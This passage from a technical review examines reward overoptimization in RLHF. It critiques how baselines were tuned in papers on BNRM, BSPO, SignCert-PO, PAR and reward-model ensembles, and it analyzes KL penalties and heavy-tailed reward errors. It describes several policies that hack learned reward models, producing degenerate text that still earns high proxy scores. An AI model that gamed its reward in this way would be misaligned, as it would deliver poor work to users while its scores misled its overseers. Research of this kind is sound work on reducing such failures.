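Duan and colleagues used different learning rates for the baselines and BNRM. When they trained reward models with LoRA, the rate was 10⁻⁵ for the baselines and 5 × 10⁻⁵ for BNRM. In full fine-tuning, the rates differed by a factor of ten. These figures are hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that every training setting except η follows GRM, an earlier reward-modeling method.

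Different learning rates can be fair, but Duan and colleagues do not describe a search for either. They report that BNRM passed 71.75% validation accuracy after a quarter of an epoch, a level the baselines struggled to reach after one and a half epochs, and they describe the training conditions as the same. If those runs used the listed rates, BNRM's was five times as high, which may explain some of its faster early progress. Its higher final accuracy of about 74% is better evidence for the method, but running a baseline at 5 × 10⁻⁵ would be the obvious check.

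The size of the gain also depends on which baseline a method is compared with. One baseline is InfoRM, a mitigation that Miao and colleagues proposed in 2024. It trains the reward model through an information bottleneck, which is meant to keep the information that predicts preferences and discard the rest. The results below are for 40,000 training pairs and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary reward model | InfoRM | BNRM |
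|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs from the training source | 68.8 | 71.6 | 74.2 |
| HHH Alignment | 70.3 | 83.9 | 83.6 |
| MT-Bench | 69.1 | 71.4 | 75.2 |
| RewardBench | 64.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

BNRM beats the ordinary model by 8 points on RewardBench but beats InfoRM by only 1.3, and InfoRM scores slightly higher on HHH Alignment. Duan and colleagues trained InfoRM at the same learning rate as the other baselines and report no search over the strength of its bottleneck. InfoRM may therefore have been only lightly tuned for this 2026 comparison, though its inventors presumably tuned it with care in 2024.

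### A stopping point can set a minimum score

All four teams trained for a fixed length. Dai and colleagues published curves for whole runs, so readers can see roughly where each baseline peaked. In an extra experiment, they used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the gold model and compared checkpoints at steps 79 and 158. PPO got worse between the two, while BSPO improved. The final BSPO policy won 63.1% of comparisons with the final PPO policy and 60.5% with the earlier one, so choosing the better PPO checkpoint lowered BSPO's win rate by only 2.6 points.

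However, even that better checkpoint, the best one measured, beat the model PPO started from in only 50.8% of comparisons, so this PPO run was a weak baseline. The experiment also did not include the baseline with a KL penalty. A lower learning rate, a tuned penalty or an earlier checkpoint might have helped.

The SignCert-PO results include a clearer example. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of instruction-following tasks, the SFT version of Qwen2.5 1.5B won 37.8% of comparisons with the reference answers. Training it with Dr.GRPO reduced this to 26.9%, even at the best of six values of β. SignCert-PO reached 48.6%, which is 21.7 points above the trained baseline but 10.8 above the SFT model. Tuning the stopping point as well would have kept the baseline from scoring below the SFT model, since training can stop at step zero. With Qwen2.5 3B, measuring from the SFT model instead of the trained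 baseline shrinks the lead from 8.5 points to 2.9, which is less than the standard deviation of SignCert-PO's own result across seeds (3.4).

Early stopping does not explain SignCert-PO's gain over Dr.GRPO on summarization with Pythia 1B. Dr.GRPO's gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell, but the SignCert-PO paper reports that even this peak was lower than SignCert-PO's final score. The comparison used only one value of β, 0.01.

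### Choosing the winning settings

The SignCert-PO team chose every method's settings by win rate under the gold model, on the same prompts used for the reported results, which makes all the scores somewhat optimistic. The bias is the same for SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO on the smaller models, where the team tried six settings for each, but it tried only three for its version of BSPO and four for its version of AdvPO, which penalizes uncertain rewards. Under the assumptions used earlier for DPO and SimPO, the best of six equally good settings beats the best of three by about 0.4 standard deviations on average. That would be far too little to explain the 20-point gap between SignCert-PO and BSPO with Pythia 1B, unless scores varied enormously between settings. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on summarization, BSPO beat SignCert-PO by 78.3% to 66.0% despite its smaller search, and trying more settings could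 only have raised its score.

Duan and colleagues chose η = 10⁻⁵ because it had the highest average accuracy over four datasets, which also appear in their main results. The choice probably matters little, since BNRM beat the ordinary reward model on all four datasets at every value they tried. Dai and colleagues found that BSPO behaved much the same at four values of one setting and at the middle three of five values of the other, though the two extreme values slowed its improvement. A larger search would probably have added little to either method's score.

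### Copied and miscalculated baseline scores

Some researchers copy baseline scores from earlier papers instead of running the baselines themselves. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) takes most of its baseline scores from an earlier paper's table, although it reruns SimPO and WPO, two relatives of DPO, with a sweep over learning rates. Copying saves compute, and it can help the baseline if the earlier team tuned it well. But a copied score also depends on that team's software, data and evaluation procedure, so a difference between the scores may have nothing to do with the new method.

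Copying a score is less risky when it comes from running a finished model on a fixed public test. Duan and colleagues copied RewardBench scores of this kind and reported that further training with their method raised an existing reward model's score from 93.1 to 93.6. Anyone can check the 93.1 by rerunning the existing model.

Their evaluation of language models trained with PPO has a more serious problem. They trained two models against their reward model and compared them on eight benchmarks with the starting models and five alternatives, including InfoRM. The average they report for their own method matches its eight scores, but the averages they report for all the baselines are lower than the actual means of their scores.

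| Average of the eight benchmarks | Starting model, as printed | Starting model, recalculated | BNRM | Gain as printed | Gain recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.83 | 67.51 | 74.98 | 12.15 | 7.47 |
| OpenRLHF Llama 3 8B SFT | 55.68 | 62.08 | 62.25 | 6.57 | 0.17 |

On the second model, almost all of the gain disappears, and four of the five alternatives score higher than BNRM. Duan and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The printed averages would fit a table that once had a ninth, much harder benchmark, on which the baselines scored about 25–29% with the first model and 2–11% with the second. If so, someone removed that benchmark and updated only the new method's average.

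The recalculated gain on the first model also comes almost entirely from two tests. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0% on TriviaQA, which asks factual questions, and from 66.5% to 83.3% on RACE, a reading test. PPO on 20,000 general instructions is unlikely to teach a model that many facts. It seems more likely that PPO changed how the model formats its answers, and the starting model may have lost marks for formatting on many questions it knew the answers to.

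Duan and colleagues also tested their PPO-trained model with human judges, which few papers in this area do. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, and on average they preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the starting model in 31%. This is some evidence that the training helped, but it does not show that BNRM was responsible, because the judges saw no answers from a model trained by PPO against an ordinary reward model.

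### Why researchers leave baselines untuned

The most common reason for limited baseline tuning is probably the compute it requires. A Dr.GRPO run with Pythia 1B took 2,000 steps of about 7.5 seconds on eight GPUs, or roughly 34 GPU-hours. Searching six values of β takes about 200 GPU-hours, and trying each at four learning rates would raise that to about 800, for one small model, one dataset and one seed. SignCert-PO searched hyperparameters where it had enough compute and disclosed which searches it had to skip.

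Researchers also have good reasons to reuse settings. Following an earlier paper, as Duan and colleagues mostly did with GRM, makes results easier to compare and removes one way to disadvantage a competing method. Maintained training libraries come with defaults that many people have already tested. The SignCert-PO team searched AdvPO's settings over the range in the original AdvPO paper, which sensibly draws on another group's experience. These reasons don't justify the lopsided searches that Ahrabian and colleagues criticized.

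Sometimes a baseline gets more help than the new method. Constrained PPO, one of the baselines for BSPO, requires a limit set at the proxy score beyond which quality starts to fall. Dai and colleagues found that score by running PPO several times and tracking the gold model's scores, then used the most cautious value. A developer without a gold model could not do this. Constrained PPO still gave unstable results, although a less cautious limit might have let it improve further.

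A gain can be real even if the baseline was not searched, and in BSPO's case there is some independent evidence. The SignCert-PO team found no public code for BSPO and wrote its own version. On summarization, this version beat Dr.GRPO with the best of six β values, 40.4% to 21.0% with Pythia 1B and 78.3% to 66.9% with Qwen2.5 1.5B. With the two larger models, it lost to Dr.GRPO with a single unsearched β, 50.0% to 63.6% and 63.1% to 89.9%. The BSPO results with the larger models come from one seed each, and the new implementation may differ from the original. But BSPO won only where the baseline's β had been searched, which is the opposite of what weak tuning would produce.

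## How far does tuning PPO and its KL coefficient go?

Several teams have worked on PPO itself, searching its settings or checking its code. Their results suggest how much stronger the lightly tuned PPO baselines in published comparisons could have been, and where tuning stops helping.

### Three changes that improved PPO in 2024

In early 2024, many of the best academic results came from DPO, while the best-known commercial chatbots had been trained with reinforcement learning. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked whether academic PPO could be made much better. They started from PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes cumulatively.

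- Advantage normalization. The advantage estimates how much better a choice turned out than expected. Normalizing it within each batch keeps the size of the updates from depending on the scale of the rewards.
- A batch size of 512.
- A moving-average reference policy. The reference policy slowly follows the policy in training instead of staying fixed at the SFT model, so the KL penalty restrains the speed of change more than the total distance.

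They tested these on dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and on APPS, a collection of programming problems, with a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama. A reward model not used in training scored the dialogue. The APPS columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts at each of three difficulty levels. Iterative DPO repeatedly samples responses from the current model, labels them and trains on them.

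| | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| + batch size 512 | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| DPO | 0.611 | – | – | – |
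| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |

On code, the changes reversed the ranking. PPO initially scored well below both the SFT model and iterative DPO, which would have suggested that PPO damages a model. Advantage normalization alone put it ahead of iterative DPO. But the reward on APPS came from running the programs on test cases, so there was no learned reward model to exploit.

On dialogue, where PPO did train against a learned reward model, PPO without the three changes already beat both kinds of DPO and achieved 94% of the final gain over the SFT model. We can therefore learn a lot from the changes about getting PPO to work on hard tasks, but rather little about reward overoptimization.

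PPO's lead over DPO on dialogue is also less certain than the scores suggest. GPT-4 compared their responses to 100 prompts, preferring PPO's on 42 and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. DPO was also tuned less than PPO here. Xu and colleagues kept the PPO checkpoint that did best on validation data, but trained DPO for a fixed number of epochs at one learning rate. They did search over DPO's batch size, and its dialogue score ranged only from 0.597 to 0.611 across three values of β.

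They also suggest a reason why DPO might do worse. Suppose there are three possible responses and the preference data contain a single pair, in which y₁ beat y₂. Any policy that never produces y₂ minimizes DPO's loss, even one that produces y₃ 90% of the time, although y₃ does not appear in the data. PPO samples from its own policy during training, so the KL penalty applies to y₃ as well.

### Implementation details

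In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the 2020 summarization work with open Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They used four random seeds per size and the same learning rate for every stage, without a sweep. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time, so a carefully built PPO baseline can be strong without much hyperparameter search.

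"The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO" documents more than 20 implementation details. The effects of several could be mistaken for reward overoptimization, or for a reduction in it, if only one side of a comparison had them.

- Many projects use a single token both to mark the end of a text and to pad short texts to equal length. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns to stop, and its responses get longer for a reason unrelated to the reward model.
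- The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the end marker, so an unfinished response has no valid score. Giving every unfinished response a score of −1 solves this and also discourages rambling.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, makes the same response get a different probability on each pass. Leaving it on makes the KL penalty unreliable.
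- PPO trains a value network to predict how much reward a partly written response will go on to earn. Starting it as a copy of the reward model improves the first updates and can reduce drift.

Huang and colleagues mostly give reasons for these choices instead of testing each one. The exception is reward whitening, which divides the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. Whitening lowered the win rate and made summaries shorter, but models trained with and without it did about equally well when their summaries were the same length. So a baseline with whitening might lose to a new method only because the judge favors longer summaries.

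### Raising β or capping the reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for two epochs, using different KL coefficients and reward caps. Raising the KL coefficient β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and raised the win rate against the SFT model, as judged by DeepSeek-V3. Capping the reward, at 5 in one run, had a similar effect.

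A larger β also blocks learning, and the damage can come on quickly. Xu and colleagues trained PPO with four values.

| β | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue score | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| APPS, 13-billion-parameter model, average solved | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |

On dialogue, PPO with no KL penalty kept 92% of the best gain over the SFT model, while β = 0.2 kept 52%. Choosing the best validation checkpoint probably protected the run without a penalty from overoptimization, which fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that the penalty acts much like early stopping. On code, β = 0.2 did almost no harm. The test-case reward was 10 for a correct program and 0 otherwise, a different scale from the learned reward used on dialogue, so the same β gave a penalty of different strength relative to the reward.

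### Preference As Reward

Fu and colleagues concluded from their runs that the reward should have an upper bound and should grow quickly at first, then level off. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), replaces the reward model's score r with

σ( r − r_ref )

where r_ref is the score of a response to the same prompt from the reference policy. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the probability that a person would prefer the new response to the reference response, according to the reward model. By default the method averages over ten reference responses, though one worked about as well. Leaving out the reference response altogether did much worse.

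The bound is meant to stabilize the value network, which learns by minimizing squared error. If a few responses earn very large rewards, they dominate the error and the network's predictions become less accurate. PPO computes its advantages from those predictions, so bad predictions make the policy updates erratic. In the training curves, the value network's loss was much steadier with PAR than with plain PPO.

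The theory behind the method is weaker than the experimental results. One theorem bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards, but the experiments used γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite. The variance is still bounded, because only the last token receives the reward model's score, and a number between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1/4. A second theorem is meant to show that the sigmoid minimizes variance, but it compares the sigmoid only with noisier signals that have the same average, so it does not show that the sigmoid is preferable to another bounded curve.

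PAR also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the reward, because its sigmoid shrinks the reward. The penalty's coefficient β was 0.005 by default. When a response scores z points above the reference, one more point raises the PAR reward by σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so plain PPO would need a β of 0.005 / [σ(z)(1 − σ(z))] to make the same trade-off between reward and drift.

| Lead over the reference response | PAR reward | Equivalent β for plain PPO |
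|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

PAR therefore works like a KL penalty that is light at first and becomes very heavy once a response scores well, which no constant β can do. But plain PPO with a β of 0.005 was a poor control, because by the time a response leads by 3 points, PAR applies about the same penalty as the β of 0.1 that improved plain PPO in the earlier runs.

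### Plain PPO at its best checkpoint

For the main comparison, Fu and colleagues ran plain PPO and eight mitigations for one epoch each and tested the final checkpoints. They then repeated the tests with each run's best checkpoint, chosen by win rate on held-out prompts. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are against the SFT model and corrected for length. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10.

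| | Win rate, final | Win rate, best checkpoint | MT-Bench, final | MT-Bench, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 50.0% | 50.0% | 4.56 | 4.56 |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 70.5% | 1.93 | 4.94 |
| Clipped rewards | 0.0% | 70.6% | 1.26 | 4.92 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% | 4.73 | 4.83 |
| Minmax | 67.0% | 69.0% | 4.88 | 4.81 |
| LSC | 47.6% | 72.2% | 4.82 | 4.89 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% | 5.06 | 4.93 |

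(WARM averages the weights of several reward models. Minmax rescales rewards to run from 0 to 1. LSC takes the logarithm of a sigmoid, which limits high rewards but not low ones.)

PAR leads plain PPO by 71 percentage points at the end of training but trails it by one point at the best checkpoints. Its whole advantage over plain PPO therefore came from where the run stopped. Fu and colleagues say that PAR does not improve peak performance, and present it as a way to widen the window in which a developer can stop training.

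The small differences among the best checkpoints are probably noise. PAR's final checkpoint scored higher than the one the researchers had selected as best, because they made the selection on a different set of prompts. With their 256 test prompts, a win rate of 70% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so several checkpoints in a run may be too close to tell apart.

Besides leaving β at 0.005, Fu and colleagues tuned the settings so that the proxy reward would keep growing, which made plain PPO look worse at the end of the epoch. That is a sensible way to provoke overoptimization for study, but a developer would tune for quality and would not release the final checkpoint, which answered a request for presentation slides with talk of "celestial gardens". The paper's abstract also overstates PAR's gain over other mitigations. It reports a lead of at least 5 points over competitors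 on AlpacaEval 2, but the results show leads over Minmax of 3.8 points with the length correction and 4.4 without it.

Still, stopping in time requires a measure of quality besides the proxy reward. Fu and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to judge ten checkpoints per run. Plain PPO and three of the reward-rescaling methods began to fail once the proxy reward reached about 6, a threshold that could not have been found from the proxy reward alone. Win rates matched the reward model's own preference probabilities up to about 0.8, then dropped suddenly. PAR also held up over a second epoch, while Minmax and WARM got worse.

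*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives further evidence on stopping training at the peak. Its experiments used a half-billion-parameter Qwen model, five seeds per method and no KL penalty. At their peaks, GRPO improved the gold reward by 1.27 and PPO by 1.20. Both gains were larger than those of four published mitigations, which were 1.00 and 0.94 for two kinds of reward model ensemble, 0.96 for BSPO and 0.87 for InfoRM.

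Only the new method did better, at 1.43. It adds a bonus for high-scoring responses that the policy is still unlikely to produce. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports setting the size of the bonus partly by comparing proxy and gold scores, then tuning the remaining settings with the stronger reward model as the judge. These choices may explain some of the method's 13% lead over GRPO, though it's unlikely that PPO or GRPO had reached the highest score possible with this proxy.

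### When the reward model is wrong near the reference policy

Tuning β chooses a point on a curve, and the reward model largely determines the curve. The solution of the penalized objective, π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z, shows why. For a large β, the policy stays close to the reference, and the gain in true quality on a given prompt is approximately

Cov(q, r) / β

where q is true quality and the covariance is over the reference policy's own responses. The KL divergence is approximately Var(r)/(2β²). Eliminating β from the two expressions gives

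gain ≈ √2 · ρ · s · d

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, s is the standard deviation of true quality and ρ is the correlation between quality and the reward model's score. β has dropped out. It sets d, the distance, but the gain per unit of distance depends on ρ. If ρ is zero, small steps gain nothing, and if it is negative, they do harm at any β. A method that raises ρ by improving the reward model can therefore do something that tuning the penalty cannot. (The approximation holds only near the reference policy, and real training does not reach the exact solution.)

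A run can do well on the penalized objective and still write poor summaries. In the summarization study, two runs of the smallest models, which had 1 billion parameters, reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. At Huang and colleagues' β of 0.05, a divergence of 85 subtracts 4.25 points from the reward. Both runs still ended with a higher penalized reward than the others, but they had learned to run words together without spaces, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

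The reward model of that size was also poor, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% and 77% for the larger reward models. This doesn't prove that ρ was negative, because the same reward model agreed with human labels 63% of the time. A larger β might have prevented the collapse by keeping the policy closer to the SFT model, but with a reward model this weak, it would mostly have limited the losses.

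The same problem may explain why Dr.GRPO ended up below the SFT model on AlpacaFarm even at its best β.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

In theory, the KL penalty can fail even when the policy hardly moves from the reference policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true quality plus an error and ask how often the reference policy's responses have extreme errors. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, there are policies with an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

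Such a policy almost always behaves like the reference policy but very occasionally gives a response with an enormous score. Suppose the probability that a score exceeds t is t⁻³, so that one response in a billion scores above 1,000. Raising that probability to one in a thousand adds at least 1 to the expected reward, at a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Raising the probability of a score above a million to one in a million also adds at least 1, at a KL divergence of about 0.00003. If the probability of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ instead, each of these changes would require a KL divergence of about 1.

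Under a heavy tail, no value of β makes the KL penalty outweigh the proxy reward gained from this exploit, because a more extreme response can always produce the same gain with less KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, it stays near the reference policy's level while the proxy reward rises sharply. Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic, meaning that training yields essentially no improvement in true quality, not that the responses are harmful.

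This proves that such policies exist, but ordinary training might never find one. PPO learns only from responses it has sampled, and a run with a million samples would probably not include a one-in-a-billion response.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested also looked mostly light-tailed. The researchers scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts with two open reward models, one built on a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and the other the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also searched for texts that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in expected reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so there could be others that Starling overrates more.

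If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the theory predicts that quality rises without limit as the KL penalty weakens, with no overoptimization. Real runs do overoptimize, so at least one assumption must be wrong, and Kwa and colleagues suspect independence. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only for middling responses. The highest proxy scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors, so strong optimization brings quality back to the average. This rise and fall resembles the usual hump-shaped curve much more than the heavy-tailed case does.

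PAR and a simple reward cap both bound the reward, which prevents the failure caused by heavy-tailed reward errors. A KL penalty alone cannot prevent this failure. Neither PAR nor the cap corrects reward errors that depend on response quality.

### Recipes without a KL term

Some recent recipes for training reasoning models drop the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* names two from 2025, Open-Reasoner-Zero, which used plain PPO with rule-based rewards, and DAPO, which removed the KL term from GRPO on the grounds that long reasoning may require a model to move far from where it began. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science problems whose developers left out the penalty because the reference policy would not fit in the memory of their two GPUs.

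These recipes do not show whether the penalty is needed with learned rewards. A program that checks a final answer against a known solution is just as accurate when the policy drifts from the reference policy and produces unfamiliar text, whereas a learned reward model becomes less reliable. Checked rewards also have flaws, since a model can reach a correct answer through unsound reasoning, but a KL penalty is a crude way to address them.

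The KL penalty can be necessary even with checked rewards. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL term collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, with errors increasing during training. The models were trained from scratch and had no reference policy, so the penalty measured distance from a recent copy of the policy. It served to keep the updates stable, not to guard against an imperfect reward.

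The more relevant cases are runs with a learned reward and no KL penalty. Xu and colleagues' dialogue run lost only 8% of the best gain when they kept its best validation checkpoint. In the half-billion-parameter Qwen experiments, PPO's gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of about 27. Fu and colleagues' plain PPO, which had a negligible penalty, went from winning 70% of comparisons to winning almost none within one epoch. A developer using a learned reward may therefore be able to omit the penalty, but only by measuring quality during training and stopping in time.

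## Do reward model ensembles beat one reward model with a tuned KL penalty?

Tuning β changes how far the policy moves but not how well the reward model ranks responses, which ensembles are meant to improve. Developers train several reward models, usually on the same preference data, and combine their scores. If the models make different mistakes, a response that one of them overrates will get ordinary scores from the others, and the ensemble can raise the reward-KL frontier, which tuning β cannot do. If they all make the same mistakes, an ensemble of five is hardly better than one model and takes about five times as much compute to run.

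### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues tested three rules for combining the scores R₁, …, R_k that k reward models give to the same response. Let μ be the average of these scores.

- Mean: μ = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
- Worst case: min(R₁, …, R_k)
- Mean minus a variance penalty: μ − λ · [ (R₁ − μ)² + … + (R_k − μ)² ] / k

The weight λ sets how strongly disagreement between the reward models lowers the reward. In the invented example below, one of five models gives a bad response far too high a reward.

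| | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad response | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 4.0 | 1.64 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Good response | 1.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |

The mean still ranks the bad response higher, because one extreme score is enough to raise its average score, while the two conservative rules rank the good response higher.

Conservative rules need the members' scores to be on a common scale, but the usual training loss does not ensure this because it depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. A reward model can therefore add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing the loss. These constants don't change how the mean ranks responses, but they can determine which model gives the lowest score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fixed this by adding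 a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

### A much smaller KL penalty

For their main PPO experiments, Coste and colleagues used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and five reward models with 44 million each. The reward models started from the same pretrained network and trained on the same data, a quarter of which was mislabelled. They differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the scoring layer. Each PPO run lasted 3,000 steps.

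Without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with β = 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. A single reward model needed β = 0.2 to keep its gold score from falling, which greatly reduced performance.

The 20-fold difference did not put the single reward model at a disadvantage in the main comparison, which used the β that gave each method its best final gold score. That β was 0.01 for the single reward model too, because it scored higher by overoptimizing somewhat than by avoiding overoptimization with a heavy penalty. The ensemble with a variance penalty still got a higher gold score than this tuned baseline on 63% of prompts when the labels were noisy and on 60% when they were clean.

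But Coste and colleagues did not tune the stopping point. They compared scores at step 3,000, when the single-model runs were already overoptimizing. In a longer test of 10,000 steps, the ensembles stayed close to their best scores, and Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. This robustness is useful, but it does not show that ensembles reach a higher peak score. With reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, the gap between ensembles and single models was clearer after 6,000 steps than after 3,000, so its size depends partly on how long the runs last.

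The half-billion-parameter Qwen experiments described earlier did compare peaks, and both kinds of ensemble peaked lower than plain PPO. The ensembles might have done better with a KL penalty or other settings, but an ensemble clearly doesn't guarantee a higher peak.

The best-of-n results have a similar weakness. Coste and colleagues report gains of about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, but measured them at n = 12,500. Some of the single reward models did best at a smaller n, and few developers would generate thousands of responses to answer one prompt. The percentages also make the gains look bigger than they were. Where the gain was 75%, the ensembles beat the single models on only about 58% of prompts.

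Combining five reward models avoids having to know which one is reliable. This bears on whether it's fair to compare five models with one. The single-model score in these experiments is an average over the five members, each used alone, and someone who had trained all five could try to keep the best one. Validation loss would have been a poor guide to that choice. In the best-of-n runs, the model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did.

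### Does β determine the variance penalty?

The variance penalty adds a setting, λ, though Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values worked about equally well. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a value for it. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain and imagine an adversary who shifts the distribution of possible rewards toward low values. The adversary pays β for each unit of KL divergence between the shifted distribution and the original. The expected reward plus this payment, at the adversary's best choice, is

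−β log E[ exp(−R/β) ] = μ − σ²/(2β) + …

where the expectation is over the possible rewards and σ² is their variance. When β is very large, the adversary can change little and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, it approaches the worst case. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the series ends after the variance term, which gives λ = 1/(2β).

The three rules are therefore versions of one formula, which helps in understanding them, but the value of λ is less well founded. Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the β of the KL penalty "for simplicity", although the two are different quantities. With β = 0.01, their formula gives λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used. The bad response in the table above would then score about −68, although every member scored it at least 0.9. Hahami and colleagues warn that the normal approximation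 can fall below the lowest member's score when β is small. The exact formula gives 0.92, which is close to the lowest member's score.

At a β as low as 0.01, then, the theory effectively implies using the worst-case rule, which has no λ to tune. The experiments by Coste and colleagues give little reason to prefer either conservative rule. With reward models of 7 million parameters, for example, PPO policies beat the single-model policies on 57.9% of prompts when trained with the worst-case rule and on 59.0% when trained with the variance penalty. Even an exact λ would be hard to exploit with a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues calculate that with five members, the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%.

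### Sweeping the KL penalty for both sides

Eisenstein and colleagues criticized Coste and colleagues for measuring the trade-off between KL divergence and reward by recording both as a single run progressed. Longer training might find a policy with higher reward than the one reached partway through the run, at the same KL divergence, so a curve drawn from one run can lie below the true frontier.

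They instead trained a separate policy for each value of β, ran each for 20,000 steps, roughly to convergence, and plotted only the end points. They used the same values of β for single reward models and ensembles, five for summarization and seven for helpful dialogue. They did not tune the stopping point, but if a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, a sweep over β should give the baseline much of the benefit of tuning it.

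They also varied how the ensemble members differed. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on the same human preferences. A fine-tune ensemble combines the five reward models that share one pretrained model, while a pretrain ensemble combines one reward model from each of the five pretraining runs.

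Changing the pretraining seed made the ensemble members more diverse. All reward models of the same size for the same task had similar accuracy on ordinary validation pairs. But when two 3-billion-parameter models each chose the best of 64 summaries, they picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model and 26% if they did not.

This diversity improved best-of-n results. In summarization, with n = 64, a larger T5 reward model compared the chosen summaries with the SFT model's. The win rates were 90.0% for the pretrain ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. In helpful dialogue, with n = 32, the corresponding win rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%.

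The table below shows how much of an ensemble's gain in reinforcement learning depends on β. It gives the larger reward model's average score for helpful dialogue, first with β = 0.025 for every method and then with each method's best β. Both kinds of ensemble used the mean of their members' rewards.

| Size of each reward model | KL coefficient | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
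|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 0.025 for all | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |
| 220 million | Best for each | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 770 million | 0.025 for all | 1.51 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| 770 million | Best for each | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.29 |
| 3 billion | 0.025 for all | 2.32 | 2.48 | 2.55 |
| 3 billion | Best for each | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.65 |

With the smallest reward models, tuning β cuts the pretrain ensemble's lead over a single reward model by about 80%, from 1.57 to 0.32. With the middle size, tuning cuts the lead by about 40%. With the largest, the lead grows from 0.23 to 0.33, because the ensembles do best with a lighter penalty than the single model. The ensemble keeps some lead at every size, but a paper that used one β for every method could have exaggerated or understated it.

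On summarization, with the KL penalty coefficient β tuned for each method, ensembles barely beat a single reward model when the reward models were smallest, but beat it by a lot when they were largest. With the largest models, the single model scored 1.73, the fine-tune ensemble 2.36 and the pretrain ensemble 2.37. All three did best at β = 0.01, the smallest value tried, so they might score higher with a smaller β.

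The evaluator may also overrate these policies, because it was trained on the same preferences as the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used a second judge, PaLM 2, which was not trained on those preferences. It also rated the ensembles higher, but it showed more overoptimization, because win rates fell at high KL divergence. The best β for real quality is therefore probably larger than the values that scored highest in the table, and the ensembles gain less at larger β. With the 3-billion-parameter models, the three dialogue scores were 1.59, 1.65 and 1.72 at β = 0.1, and all three were 0.76 at β = 0.3.

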